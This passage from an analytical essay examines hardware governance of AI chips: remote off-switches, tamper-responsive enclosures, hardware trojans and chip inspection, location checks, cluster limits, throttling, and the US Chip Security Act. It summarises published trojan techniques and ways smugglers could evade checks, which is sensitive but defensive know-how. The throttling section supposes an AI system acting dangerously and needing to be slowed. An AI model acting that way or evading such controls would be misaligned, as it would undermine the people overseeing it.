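Petrie's emergency routes, a satellite link or a courier, would help if the authoriser could still sign. At 10 kilobytes a chip, the nonces for 100,000 chips would take up one gigabyte and fit on a memory stick. But the nonces have to reach the authoriser and the licences have to come back. If the power failed again while the courier was travelling, the blocks would presumably generate new nonces, and the licences would no longer work.

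The blocks that count their licences could solve this problem, though Petrie proposes them for a different reason. Their next few nonces are predictable, so an authoriser could sign a small reserve of licences in advance for the owner to use after a restart. As with stockpiled offline licences, a larger reserve would let a smuggled chip run for longer after a refusal. The reserve would help only if every block on the chip worked this way. If the chip mixed designs to protect the regulator against surprises, any block that still waited for an answer to a fresh random number would keep the chip from working properly.

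The glitch detectors cause a similar problem in normal operation, since a fault in the power supply can resemble an attack. If each detector wrongly reset its block once in 10,000 years, independently of the others, a chip with 10,000 blocks would average one false reset a year, and a cluster of 16,000 chips would average about 44 a day. *Technical Options* reports that Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or fewer than nine a day, when it trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s. To keep false resets to one a day across the cluster, each detector would have to average about 440,000 years between mistakes. Real disturbances would often hit many blocks on one chip together, so fewer chips would be affected, but the detectors would still have to be extremely reliable or less sensitive.

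FlexHEG has a more physical version of this problem. For security, nobody should open an enclosure after it is sealed, so GPUs that break inside can't be replaced. If an enclosure holds one GPU, a failure loses only that GPU. Larger enclosures are quicker to design, but if 3% of GPUs failed each year, a sealed rack of 72 would lose about ten within five years, or 14% of its capacity. Designers could include spares from the start. *Technical Options* guesses that owners would accept an extra cost of 1 to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation, and 20% only with strong support from the top.

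An enclosure that destroys the chip also makes a false alarm a permanent loss. Among a million separately enclosed GPUs, one false alarm per thousand enclosures per year would destroy 1,000 GPUs a year, worth $30 million. The industry could absorb that, but the loss would be much worse if one cause set off many enclosures together. A cooling failure could set off the temperature sensors meant to catch an attacker who heats or freezes the chip. Such a failure could affect a whole hall, and 10,000 GPUs are worth $300 million. Keeping the response separate from the guarantee processor prevents anyone from ordering it remotely, but might not stop an intruder who had taken control of the cooling from triggering it.

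Designers face a similar choice with the battery. If the enclosure treats a dead battery as an attack, GPUs left too long in a warehouse will destroy themselves. If it doesn't, an attacker can wait for the battery to run down.

Much of this damage is avoidable if the enclosure only wipes its keys or shows that someone has opened it. A technician could then repair the GPU in front of an inspector, who would reseal it and issue new keys. Tamper evidence harms honest owners less and is easier to build, but it cannot stop a chip that nobody can inspect. A regulator who wants to be able to stop such chips has to accept that some honest owners will lose working hardware.

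### What exists and how long the rest would take

Ansari rates both the off-switch and FlexHEG as requiring research and development, which on his scale means they are plausible but lack working prototypes. As of April 2026, nobody had manufactured either design or tested it against physical attack, and there still seems to be no public report of anyone doing so.

Work on the components is further along. The FlexHEG project has a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use in fine detail. TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware, though its recruitment notice gives no test results. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) builds on an earlier system, tested on a complete server under realistic conditions, that detects intrusion from changes in the radio waves inside a case. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain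 attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) reports tests of the destructive response on an older Nvidia GPU, in which some arrangements destroyed the chip and others failed. None of this shows that the sensors, cooling, processor and destructive response would work together for years in a data centre.

Documents from mid-2026 still treat the complete device as future work. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for tamper protection around an accelerator's cores and memory, and warns buyers to approach chipmakers during the design stage. *AI Security Priorities* lists a tamper-resistant GPU module among its suggested projects. It also repeats CNAS's January 2024 estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, so the expected time had not visibly shortened in two and a half years.

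Development takes only half the total time, because old chips stay in use. CNAS allowed another four years for the new ones to become widespread. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates a similar total of 3.7 to 7.9 years, with one to four years to change the leading designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones at the frontier. A separate team could add a tamper-evident version to existing hardware in two to four years, for $10 million to $100 million, if it turned out to fit easily.

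By CNAS's figures, a chipmaker that started work on a tamper-resistant design in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari estimates that chip manufacturing may stay concentrated enough to impose such a design until about 2032 under pessimistic assumptions, or 2036 under optimistic ones. The slower schedule fits only the optimistic estimate, and neither schedule includes time to replace a generation of chips after someone finds a flaw.

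This is one reason to consider checks outside the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes devices that copy the traffic entering and leaving a cluster and record a fingerprint of it, so that neither side in a treaty has to trust a processor the other side made. The parts, such as passive splitters for optical cables, are on the market, and the paper estimates that they could handle the output of 100,000 GPUs. The complete system is still a concept, and physical security would be the main difficulty at full scale. It also can't stop a smuggled chip. But if one of the devices failed, a technician could replace it under inspection without opening a GPU.

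## Hardware trojans and checking what a manufactured chip contains

Every control described so far depends on the factory making the chip as designed. A hardware trojan is a malicious change made to a chip during design or manufacture. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a study of how to find such changes, Puschner, Moos and colleagues give a kill switch as their first example of what a trojan could do.

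A buyer needs to know that the chip contains the declared licence check and no hidden switch, while a regulator needs to know that nobody weakened the check at the factory, for instance to let favoured customers ignore it. Both therefore want evidence that the manufactured chip matches an agreed design. The buyer has the harder problem, because one altered chip may be enough to leak secrets, whereas a developer who wants to escape a limit on training needs thousands of unlocked chips.

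### Where a change can enter

Engineers describe a chip in code. Design software translates the code into logic gates, picks a ready-made layout (a "standard cell") for each gate, and connects the cells with wires. The factory turns the resulting layout file into masks, the stencils for printing each layer of the chip. Another plant may then package the finished processor with its memory.

| Stage | Who could make the change | What might reveal it |
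|---|---|---|
| Purchased design blocks | The supplier | A review of the block's code, if the supplier provides it |
| In-house design | A rogue employee | A review by colleagues |
| Design software | The software's maker, or someone who tampered with it | Comparing the software's output with the original code |
| Layout file and masks | Someone who intercepts the file, or a factory employee | Comparing the finished chip with the original file |
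| Fabrication | The factory or one of its engineers | The same comparison, though it can miss some changes |
| Packaging | The packaging plant | An X-ray that shows an extra chip or connection |

Chipmakers could buy the licence check as a ready-made block, since Petrie expects them to add security blocks as they add other bought-in parts. Suppliers deliver blocks as readable code, as a network of gates or as a finished layout, according to *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (2022). A regulator would want readable code, because a finished layout is much harder to review.

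### Changes that are hard to see

Manufacturers turn silicon into transistors by adding traces of other elements, a process called doping. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed that someone could sabotage a circuit by changing only the doping of some transistors. The wires and visible shapes stay the same, but the altered gates no longer respond properly to their inputs. One of the two circuits studied was a random-number generator.

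Petrie's off-switch depends on a random number generator for its nonces. If a factory change left a block with only a thousand possible nonces, an owner could collect a licence for each one and reuse them forever, even though the block's signature check still worked correctly.

In *A2* (2016), Yang, Hicks and colleagues hid a trojan's trigger in a single added gate. A trigger that waits for a rare series of events normally needs a digital counter made of hundreds of gates. A2 uses a capacitor instead, which gains a little charge each time a chosen event happens and otherwise slowly loses it. A program that repeats the event fast enough fills the capacitor and sets off the attack, while ordinary use and factory tests almost never do. On an AI chip, such a trigger would need no network command, and anyone who could rent time on the chip might be able to run the program.

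The most recent result is a trojan that needs no added parts. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) compared the standard cells in four chips and found pairs that do opposite things but look alike under an electron microscope, such as a buffer, which passes on its input unchanged, and an inverter, which reverses it. In the chip with the smallest features, five such pairs had their vias, the vertical metal connections, in identical places.

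The researchers then designed a backdoor for Ibex, an open-source processor core. Swapping two cells in one version, and three in another, made the circuit that checks a program's privileges always grant permission, and no wires had to be moved. They never manufactured the altered core, but they had real images of the cells involved, so they could judge how it would look to an inspector.

All this is evidence of what attackers could do, but there is much less evidence that anyone has done it. Becker and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had reported a hardware trojan in practice. According to *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks*, however, an undocumented backdoor came to light in 2012 in Actel/Microsemi chips for military use. It could be used to extract secret keys and take full control of the chip. Becker and colleagues presumably didn't count this backdoor, but it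 hardly matters to a buyer whether a saboteur or the manufacturer put it there.

### Forty changes in four chips

Puschner and colleagues ran the best public test of whether inspectors can find such changes. They had four chips, with features of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm), and the design files for each. Since they couldn't alter finished chips, one group altered the files instead, adding or replacing ten cells per chip. The other group, without knowing where the changes were, looked for mismatches between the files and the chips, which contained 3.4 million cells in total.

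The searchers milled and etched away the silicon on the back of each chip until they reached the lowest layer, where the cells are. They took thousands of images with a scanning electron microscope, lined them up with the design file, and had software compare each cell with others of the same type. They found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three they missed were on the 28 nm chip.

The software also flagged 517 cells that nobody had altered, 360 of them on the 28 nm chip. Dirt caused some of these errors. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that one speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells this small. The team hoped that a clean room and a better microscope would improve the results.

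Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images and showed that better equipment would solve only part of the problem. Their method averages many examples of each cell and compares the positions of the vias, and it caught all 40 changes. But Puschner's team had placed those changes at random, and a skilled attacker would choose cells that look alike. When Dorschel and colleagues tested swaps between the most similar cells, their method missed most of the swaps involving the five identical pairs.

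They also found a defence with little overhead, which is to leave the lookalike cells out of the design. For the 28 nm chip, they told the design software not to use nine types of cell, which increased the area by 0.013% and the power use by 0.022%. An attacker at the factory could still put in one of the banned cells, but the swap would be visible because nothing in the design would resemble it.

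This defence works only against swaps. A factory that changes the doping can still escape notice, although Dorschel and colleagues say special electron-microscope techniques can reveal some doping differences, at a high cost over a whole chip. They studied only four cell libraries, none as advanced as the one in an H100, and expect more lookalikes as features shrink.

Designers can also try to leave no room in a chip's layout for an attacker to add a trojan. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams with a total of 23 chip designers tried to harden layouts for a 7 nm process, while three attackers tried to insert trojans. Even the highly optimised layouts had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit.

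### From a square millimetre to a whole accelerator

The 28 nm chip had an area of interest of just under one square millimetre, and imaging it took about 36 hours. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* says that advanced chips hold more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre, so the 80 billion in an H100 accelerator would need up to about 800 square millimetres. At the same speed, one microscope would take 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years, to image that area. The same rate of false alarms per square millimetre would produce about 300,000 of them, which would take 5,000 hours to check at one minute each.

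These figures are probably too low, because finer features need finer images, and halving the width of each pixel quadruples the number of pixels. But a microscope built for the job, which Puschner's team didn't have, might work faster, and a laboratory could run many at once. A rich government could inspect one accelerator this way, but the inspection would destroy the chip and show only its lowest layer. Detecting changes in the wiring above would take more images.

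X-rays can image the inside of a chip without removing its layers. The sharpest method is ptychography. A machine moves the sample through an X-ray beam in small overlapping steps and records how the X-rays scatter at each one. A computer then calculates the image, because no lens can focus X-rays finely enough. *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz, 2024) reports a resolution of 4 nm on a commercial 7 nm chip, enough to study individual transistors. However, the team scanned a piece less than 5 micrometres wide that they had cut out of the chip, and the scan took 40 hours, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024).

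The table shows how long one instrument would need for an 800 mm² chip at the speeds researchers have reached. For the methods that measure volume, it assumes a depth of 5 micrometres.

| Method | Result | Time for a whole accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope | 0.96 mm² of a 28 nm chip in 36 hours | 3.4 years |
| Ptychography on a cut-out sample | 4 nm resolution, about 130 cubic micrometres in 40 hours | About 140,000 years |
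| Ptychography on a flat chip | 19 nm resolution, a circle 40 micrometres wide in 60 hours | About 4,400 years |
| Tabletop X-ray | 75–80 nm resolution, 1,200 cubic micrometres in 10 hours | About 3,800 years |
| Infrared camera | Details of about 1 micrometre, a few seconds per photograph | Minutes |

Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2020) report the flat-chip result in *Chip Scan*. Their instrument doesn't need a cut-out sample, but it can examine only a 1.2 by 1.2 centimetre area, which is too small for an H100. They matched part of the wiring of a 16 nm chip to its design file, and their software found the errors they had planted in the file.

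X-ray sources are improving. According to Physics Today, an upgrade of the Swiss synchrotron, the building-sized machine that supplied the X-rays, could in theory cut the 40 hours to one. Imaging the whole AI accelerator would still take about 3,500 years. The upgrade is now finished, but the best resolution mentioned in Holler's *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS* (2026) is still 4 nm. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) says that such methods are too slow for inspecting microchips on a large scale.

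Few inspectors have a synchrotron, so a tabletop machine would be more practical. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) describe one they built at NIST, the US standards agency. It collects data 20 times as fast as its predecessor, with 40 times as many X-ray photons, and they think two hours would have been enough for an image of similar quality. But they tested it on a 130 nm chip that they had first ground thin, and the machine's resolution is too coarse for the smallest wires in an AI accelerator.

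Infrared inspection is fast enough to use on every chip. Silicon is transparent to light at wavelengths slightly over 1,000 nm, which an ordinary digital camera can detect without its infrared filter. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, used this to photograph chips through their exposed backs while they were still attached to circuit boards. Inspecting a chip in place avoids sending it to a laboratory and back, which would involve many people handling it.

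The photographs show large structures, such as blocks of memory, and can reveal an extra one. They don't show individual gates, so they would miss all three trojans described above. Huang proposes combining the photographs with a self-test, in which the chip checks itself and reports the result. A trojan could fake the right answers, but that takes extra circuitry, and a well-designed test can require so much of it that the infrared image changes. Huang roughly estimates that circuitry to store a few extra bits of data would be enough to change the image of a 28 nm chip. Chips with smaller features would need more.

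None of these experiments included stacked memory. An accelerator's package holds several stacks of thin memory chips, usually from another manufacturer, beside the processor, so a full inspection would involve dozens of chips. A laboratory using an electron microscope would have to take each stack apart. Infrared light would reflect off the first layer of metal it reached, so a camera could image only the top chip. Petrie suggests placing some security blocks in the logic layer of a memory stack, where an attacker would struggle to reach them, but this would also make them hard to inspect.

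Electrical tests avoid the problem of imaging. They can reveal a trojan that draws power or slows a signal, but a small trojan barely changes measurements of a large chip. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), a paper on built-in self-tests, such measurements typically can't find a trojan more than 10,000 times smaller than the design, which for an H100 means one with fewer than 8 million transistors. The limit may have improved since 2015, but the A2 trojan needs only a capacitor and a few transistors.

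### How many chips to destroy

Petrie proposes to counter tampering at the factory by auditing the design, then taking apart and imaging a statistical sample of the finished chips. If a share *f* of the chips contain a trojan and inspectors never miss one, they will find at least one altered chip in a random sample of *n* with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Altered chips in a million | Chance of finding one in a sample of 300 | Sample needed for a 95% chance | Cost of that sample at $30,000 a chip |
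|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (1%) | 95% | 300 | $9 million |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 26% | 3,000 | $90 million |
| 100 (0.01%) | 3% | 30,000 | $900 million |

Imaging the chips would cost more than the chips themselves. At the speed of the 28 nm test, one microscope would take about 1,000 years to image 300 accelerators. The inspectors would also miss some trojans. If they recognised an altered chip 70% of the time (Puschner's team found seven of the ten changes at 28 nm), the chance of detection in the first row would fall from 95% to 88%. If a change didn't show up in the images, the chance of detecting it would be zero however many chips they destroyed.

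Sampling works best when every chip contains the trojan, because one good inspection would expose it. An attacker with a particular victim needs to alter only the chips that victim will receive. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) describes how a factory could do this by using a separate mask for a small part of a batch. If 100 altered chips go to one government laboratory, inspectors who sample the whole year's production will almost certainly miss them.

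The laboratory could do better by sampling its own delivery. If all 100 of its chips contained the trojan, destroying one would be enough to find it. An attacker who expected this would alter only two chips, which may be enough for spying. The laboratory would then have to destroy 78 of the 100 for a 95% chance of finding an altered one.

Allocating chips to customers at random is a cheaper defence. If the factory can't know which chips a customer will get, it has to alter many of them to reach that customer. It would have to alter 1% of all production to have a 63% chance of getting at least one altered chip into a delivery of 100, and inspecting a sample of 300 would probably expose that. Random allocation protects small buyers much better than large ones. A company that buys 100,000 chips would almost certainly receive an altered one even if the factory had altered only 0.01%.

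Random inspection works better for the regulator. A developer that wanted 10,000 chips with a broken licence check, out of a million, would need 1% of production, so inspecting 300 chips would probably catch it. But the sample has to come from all the chips that the factory makes. In an earlier survey, Huang opened memory cards sold under the same brand and product name and found very different chips inside, some of them apparently from secret production runs. If a factory made 10,000 unlocked accelerators in such a run, it would keep them out of the inspector's sample.

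### What open-source designs can and cannot prove

One reply to these worries is to publish the design of the part that enforces the rules. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for a root of trust. Ansari notes that Petrie and colleagues recommended both for the guarantee processor in their sealed enclosure, so that outsiders could audit it. This deals well with the first stages in the table, because a buyer can read the code, test it and check proofs about it instead of trusting a supplier's finished layout.

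Published files don't show what the factory made, however. With open-source software, a user can often compile the published code and confirm that the result matches the program a company distributes, bit for bit. Users can't make the same comparison for a chip, because reading its transistors back out as a file requires the kind of imaging described above. Turning the code into silicon also requires design tools, a cell library and a set of masks, which usually belong to companies that don't publish them.

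Dorschel and colleagues put a backdoor in Ibex, the processor OpenTitan uses, by swapping cells in the layout file. They did not change Ibex's public code, so someone auditing it would have found nothing wrong. Attestation would not reveal the change either, because an altered chip can run the approved firmware and sign a genuine report.

Open designs make physical inspection more useful. Huang points out that when the design is secret, inspectors don't know what they should see. With an open design, they can compare every structure with the published plan and concentrate on the circuits that matter most.

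### A governance chip small enough to inspect

If a whole accelerator is too big to image, the licence check could run on a small separate chip. Puschner's team imaged 571,000 cells on a 65 nm chip in about 23 hours. At that rate, a 65 nm governance chip with a million cells would take about 40 hours. A sample of 300 would take one microscope about 17 months, compared with 1,000 years for the accelerators, and destroying the chips would cost very little.

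Older technology also makes the images easier to interpret. The 65 nm library was the only one of the four with no identical pairs of cells, and a designer could exclude the few that looked similar. Inspectors could photograph every chip outside the microscope sample in infrared and run a self-test on it. A trojan with a trigger like A2's could still escape both checks, so inspectors would have to find it in the microscope sample.

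The chip can stay this simple only if its job is simple. Checking a licence every few days takes little computing power, but a 65 nm chip could hardly keep up with the traffic that Petrie and colleagues' guarantee processor has to inspect. A chip fast enough for that would need a more advanced factory, and it would be harder to inspect for the same reasons the accelerator is.

Rival states could inspect the governance chips together. They would pick chips at random from the same batch, and each would examine its share in its own laboratory, so neither would have to trust the other's equipment. If the design were public, inspection wouldn't reveal trade secrets, whereas a complete set of images of an Nvidia accelerator would be close to a copy of its design. The number of factories is also manageable. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen plants able to make chips below 14 nm in 2023,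 although many more could make a 65 nm governance chip.

Ansari rates ordinary physical inspection as possible today. But he also describes a proposed scale of four levels of assurance for AI audits. Destructive tests of sample hardware belong to the highest level, which, according to the proposal itself, isn't yet technically or organisationally feasible. Inspectors would also have to finish before anyone sealed the chips into tamper-detecting enclosures. After that, seals and records would have to show that the chips in the data centre came from the inspected batch.

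Inspecting a separate governance chip and finding no trojan would not rule out one in the accelerator. The licence check works only if the accelerator cannot run without permission, and a factory could weaken that restriction in the accelerator's own circuits. The buyer would know that the declared switch does only what its published design specifies, but not whether the accelerator contains another switch. China's suspicions about Nvidia's chips concern the accelerator, so the inspection wouldn't settle them.

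## Narrower controls that check location, limit clusters or slow chips down

Hardened locks, machine-checked proofs and factory inspections are all meant to make a shutdown feature safe. Another strategy is to leave that feature out and use a more limited control. If the control can only report where a chip is, a thief who steals its keys can fake the chip's location but can't switch the chip off. The drawback is that a smuggler who already has the chip can go on using it.

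### Timing a signal

A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and sends back. Because no signal travels faster than light, the round-trip time sets an upper limit on the distance between the chip and the server.

If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 × *t*/2 kilometres away, so a reply within five milliseconds puts it within 750 km. Suppose an exporter sells chips to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 km from Shenzhen in southern China. A reply from Shenzhen to a server in Kuala Lumpur would take at least 17 milliseconds, so a five-millisecond limit would rule out China but not Singapore.

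The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). That is demanding, because light in optical fibre covers 50 miles and back in 0.8 milliseconds, and each extra millisecond of delay from a slow network or the chip's own signing adds about 100 km to the apparent distance. Enforcing export law mostly requires distinguishing Malaysia from China, which is much easier.

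Delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so the server can avoid wrongly flagging a chip by querying it many times and using the fastest reply. If each reply independently had a 50% chance of being late, the chance of 20 late replies in a row would be about one in a million.

A smuggler can fool ordinary attestation by relaying the question through a computer in an approved country. Timing the reply also prevents this, because sending the question on to the smuggled chip and back delays the reply. To reply in time, a smuggler would have to extract the GPU's signing key and install it in a computer near the server. Researchers have extracted such a key from an Intel server with less than $1,000 of equipment, though apparently nobody has published a way to extract one from an H100.

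A smuggler could more easily let the chips go silent and say they broke. That might work for a few chips, but the smuggler in the Malaysian case that CNAS described had 2,400. If one chip in 10,000 fails each day, as assumed earlier, a customer of that size would expect a failure about every four days, so 2,400 silent chips in one week would be hard to explain. The regulator would find out within days, whereas investigators now take years. It could then pursue the buyer or block further sales, but the chips would keep running in China.

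A location check also does not identify who is using a chip. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that US lawmakers worry that Chinese companies are using restricted chips over the internet. Chips used this way can still pass a location check, because they can be where the exporter said they would be.

The risk to the owner depends on what else the checking software can do. The Action Fund says the software couldn't disable a chip or alter its performance. That would be true of a program that can only read a timer and request a signature, but it might not be true if the program had administrator rights over the server, because an attacker who took it over would gain those rights. PLATINUM's use of Intel's remote-administration feature shows that attackers can use privileged software for purposes it wasn't designed for.

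### Which chips may communicate at full speed

A regulator could instead restrict only which other chips each chip can exchange data with at full speed. RAND's January 2024 report called the permitted group a "fixed set".

A limit on cluster size is appealing because it would slow large training runs but hardly affect customers who only run finished models. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 116 days on 10,000 chips and more than 12 years on 256. A few dozen chips are usually enough to run a finished model.

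How much an attacker could do depends on whether anyone can change the sets after sale. If a signed message can change them, a thief with the signing key could split a cluster of 10,000 GPUs into 10,000 sets of one. Small jobs would continue, but a large training run would stop, as it would with a kill switch. If the factory fixes the sets permanently, there is no key to steal, but the owner can't replace a broken chip with one from outside the set. At a failure rate of 3% a year, a set of 256 would lose about 36 chips in five years. Including spares in each set is probably better than allowing changes after sale, although it gives the owner a slightly larger cluster at the start.

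The limit may also weaken as training methods improve. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters across many sets of chips, which have to exchange 200 gigabytes of updates after each step. The exchange takes four seconds at 50 gigabytes a second, but 200 seconds at one gigabyte a second. If the calculations for each step take ten seconds, the slower link makes training 15 times slower.

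But the developer could let each set train by itself for 100 steps before exchanging anything. Those 100 steps would take 1,200 seconds over the slow link, less than the 1,400 seconds they would take over the fast link with an exchange after every step. The sets' copies of the model would diverge between exchanges, so the model would learn less from each step, but researchers can keep working on that problem long after the chips have left the factory. A fixed set would therefore delay developers for an uncertain length of time. Outsiders also can't yet check the limit through Nvidia's attestation.

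### Slowing a chip through its memory

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) treat slowing a chip as a control in its own right rather than a penalty for some other breach. They want a way to restrain an AI system that may be acting dangerously when nobody is sure enough to shut it down. The slowed model takes longer to do the same work, or its operator switches to a weaker model, and either way people have more time to investigate.

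The design restricts the flow of data to the GPU's arithmetic circuits without changing the circuits themselves. It acts on the L2 cache, which holds recently used data for the whole chip, and on "shared memory", a small, fast store inside each of the chip's cores. The effect depends on whether a language model is in the prefill phase, when it reads the whole prompt at once, or the decode phase, when it writes the answer piece by piece.

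| Control | What it does | Speed lost in prefill | Speed lost in decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 size | Closes part of the cache to new data | 80% | 3% |
| L2 delay | Holds each request before the cache answers | 3% | 80% |
| L2 bandwidth | Lets the cache respond only once every few cycles | 66% | 19% |
| Shared-memory access | Makes sections of a core's memory take turns | 63% | 17% |

These figures come from a simulation of Nvidia's A100 at the deepest setting, with one-eighth of the normal resource or eight times the normal delay. The design looks cheap to build because each control needs at most about 10,700 flip-flops (circuits that store one bit each) and resembles something that processors already contain. Intel, for example, lets operators reserve parts of a CPU's cache for important programs.

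The controls also act quickly. Limiting access to shared memory takes full effect within about 5,000 clock cycles. Shrinking the cache takes about 80,000 cycles, or 57 microseconds at the A100's clock speed, because old data stays usable until new data replaces it. The paper converts this to about 50 milliseconds, which seems to be an error.

To trigger throttling, Ma and Forzani suggest either a detector on the chip, which would depend on progress in understanding what AI models are doing, or a signed message from an outside authority. A signed message would slow the chip on command, so a thief with the signing key could slow it too. For the owner, deep throttling is hardly narrower than a kill switch. If halting a million chips costs $48 million a day in lost rent, cutting their speed by 80% costs about $38 million.

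A slowdown control would be narrower if no command could push the chip below a certain speed. Ma and Forzani mention that the cache settings could be stored in read-only memory to save space. This would also fix the most restrictive cache setting at the factory, so a thief with the key couldn't change it. But a designer who promised owners a minimum speed would have to test the controls in combination. Two independent controls that each halve the speed would together leave a quarter of it. Most pairs in the simulation slowed the chip less than independent controls would, because both controls caused the same bottleneck, but shrinking the cache while slowing the main memory slowed it more.

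The controls can distinguish prefill from decode, but they can't distinguish a dangerous model from one used by a hospital. Shared-memory throttling has the advantage that it can apply to individual cores, so other customers of the same GPU keep their speed, whereas changes to the L2 cache affect everyone on the chip.

Throttling on command does little against smugglers, who can cut the network cable. RAND's licence-based throttle avoids this problem but makes the owner depend on the licensing service again. The paper also assumes that no attacker can alter the chip's hardware, so it doesn't address an owner with a laboratory capable of doing so. Throttling is best suited to a data centre whose operator wants it, perhaps because the operator is worried about its own AI agents.

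### The Chip Security Act from May 2025 to June 2026

Of these narrower controls, only location checks have come close to becoming law. U.S. Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan introduced the first House version of the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025. It gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require that advanced chips for export carry "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification".

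The Secretary would also have had a year to study further mechanisms, including "workload verification methods", which check what a chip is computing, and "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. Luke O'Grady of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law read the similar provision in the Senate version as a path to a kill switch.

The House bill went beyond a study. If the Secretary found a mechanism appropriate, the bill would have required the Secretary to mandate it on exported chips within two years of finishing the assessment. One permitted purpose was any "national security or foreign policy objective" that the Secretary considered appropriate. The bill did not mention kill switches, but a Secretary who concluded that remote disabling was appropriate would have had to mandate it without another vote in Congress, so O'Grady's worry was reasonable on this text.

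Two months later, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement for the whole bill, added a clause about kill switches. It also broadened the definition of a security mechanism to include on-site audits, inventories and periodic certifications by a US-based company that controls the chips. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version that kept these options. The bill's central requirement, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), is a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, "to the maximum extent practicable".

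In June, Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Commerce would first have to study the available mechanisms and report to Congress, and the requirement would apply only to the extent that it was consistent with the report's recommendations.

| Text | What an exported chip needs | Deadline | Stronger mechanisms later | Kill switches |
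|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 bill | Location verification | 180 days | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | No mention |
| July 2025 draft | A security mechanism, which can be an audit or a signal check | One year | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | No duty to require one |
| June 2026 amendment | A mechanism that can reliably reveal diversion, with the same options | One year | Commerce may require those it finds appropriate | No duty to require one |

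The June amendment also dropped workload verification, the methods for modifying illegally acquired chips and the open-ended foreign-policy purpose. This significantly narrows the powers that alarmed critics. But Commerce would still examine "any other method" it considered suitable for preventing unauthorised use, so the list of possible mechanisms remains open.

### "Not required" and "prohibited"

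Both sides argue about these words near the end of the June amendment: "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here means making a chip work only in approved places, much like Representative Foster's 2025 idea of chips that would not boot anywhere else.

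This clause removes any duty to require such mechanisms, but it doesn't forbid the Secretary from requiring them. Elsewhere the amendment gives the Secretary discretion to require "enhanced" mechanisms, and it leaves the government's other export-enforcement powers unchanged. A future Secretary who wanted licences that expire could argue that Congress had left the department free to require them. A chipmaker would reply that Congress had named kill switches because it didn't want them. The chipmaker might win, but the wording doesn't settle the question.

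Supporters tend to describe this imprecisely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund states that the act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. It cites this same clause, which covers mechanisms that undermine a chip's cybersecurity but doesn't mention backdoors or spyware. Critics who call the act a kill-switch mandate are also wrong, especially about its later versions.

Congress could end this part of the dispute by replacing "construed to direct the Secretary to require" with a plain prohibition. Supporters who say they don't want a kill switch would lose nothing. If they resisted the change, their resistance would support O'Grady's suspicions better than anything in the present text does.

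### Privacy, mission creep and cost

In reply to the privacy objection, the Action Fund argues that knowing a chip is within about 50 miles of a given place reveals much less than the data operators already collect. Operators monitor the power use and temperature of every GPU, and power readings can reveal when a company is training a model. The group also says that companies would keep the location data and tell the government only about credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

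The comparison is fair, but the bill doesn't guarantee the second point. All three House texts let the Secretary verify the location and ownership of exported chips directly. They also let the Secretary keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user, and demand the information needed to maintain it. That record would show where the world's advanced AI computing outside the United States is located and who uses it. Foreign intelligence services would want it, and so would companies curious about their competitors' plans. A leak couldn't stop any chips from working, but it would be irreversible. Recording only the country each chip is in would reduce the damage, though even a count of each company's chips by country is commercially sensitive.

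The objection about mission creep is harder to answer. A chip that regularly signs a challenge from a distant server already does half of what an online licence check requires. To add the other half, the manufacturer would need to change the firmware so that the chip waits for approval before it works. The June amendment would not remove the ability to make this change, but it could slow it down by requiring Commerce to consult the public, study whether a new mechanism introduces vulnerabilities, and give priority to reducing cybersecurity risk.

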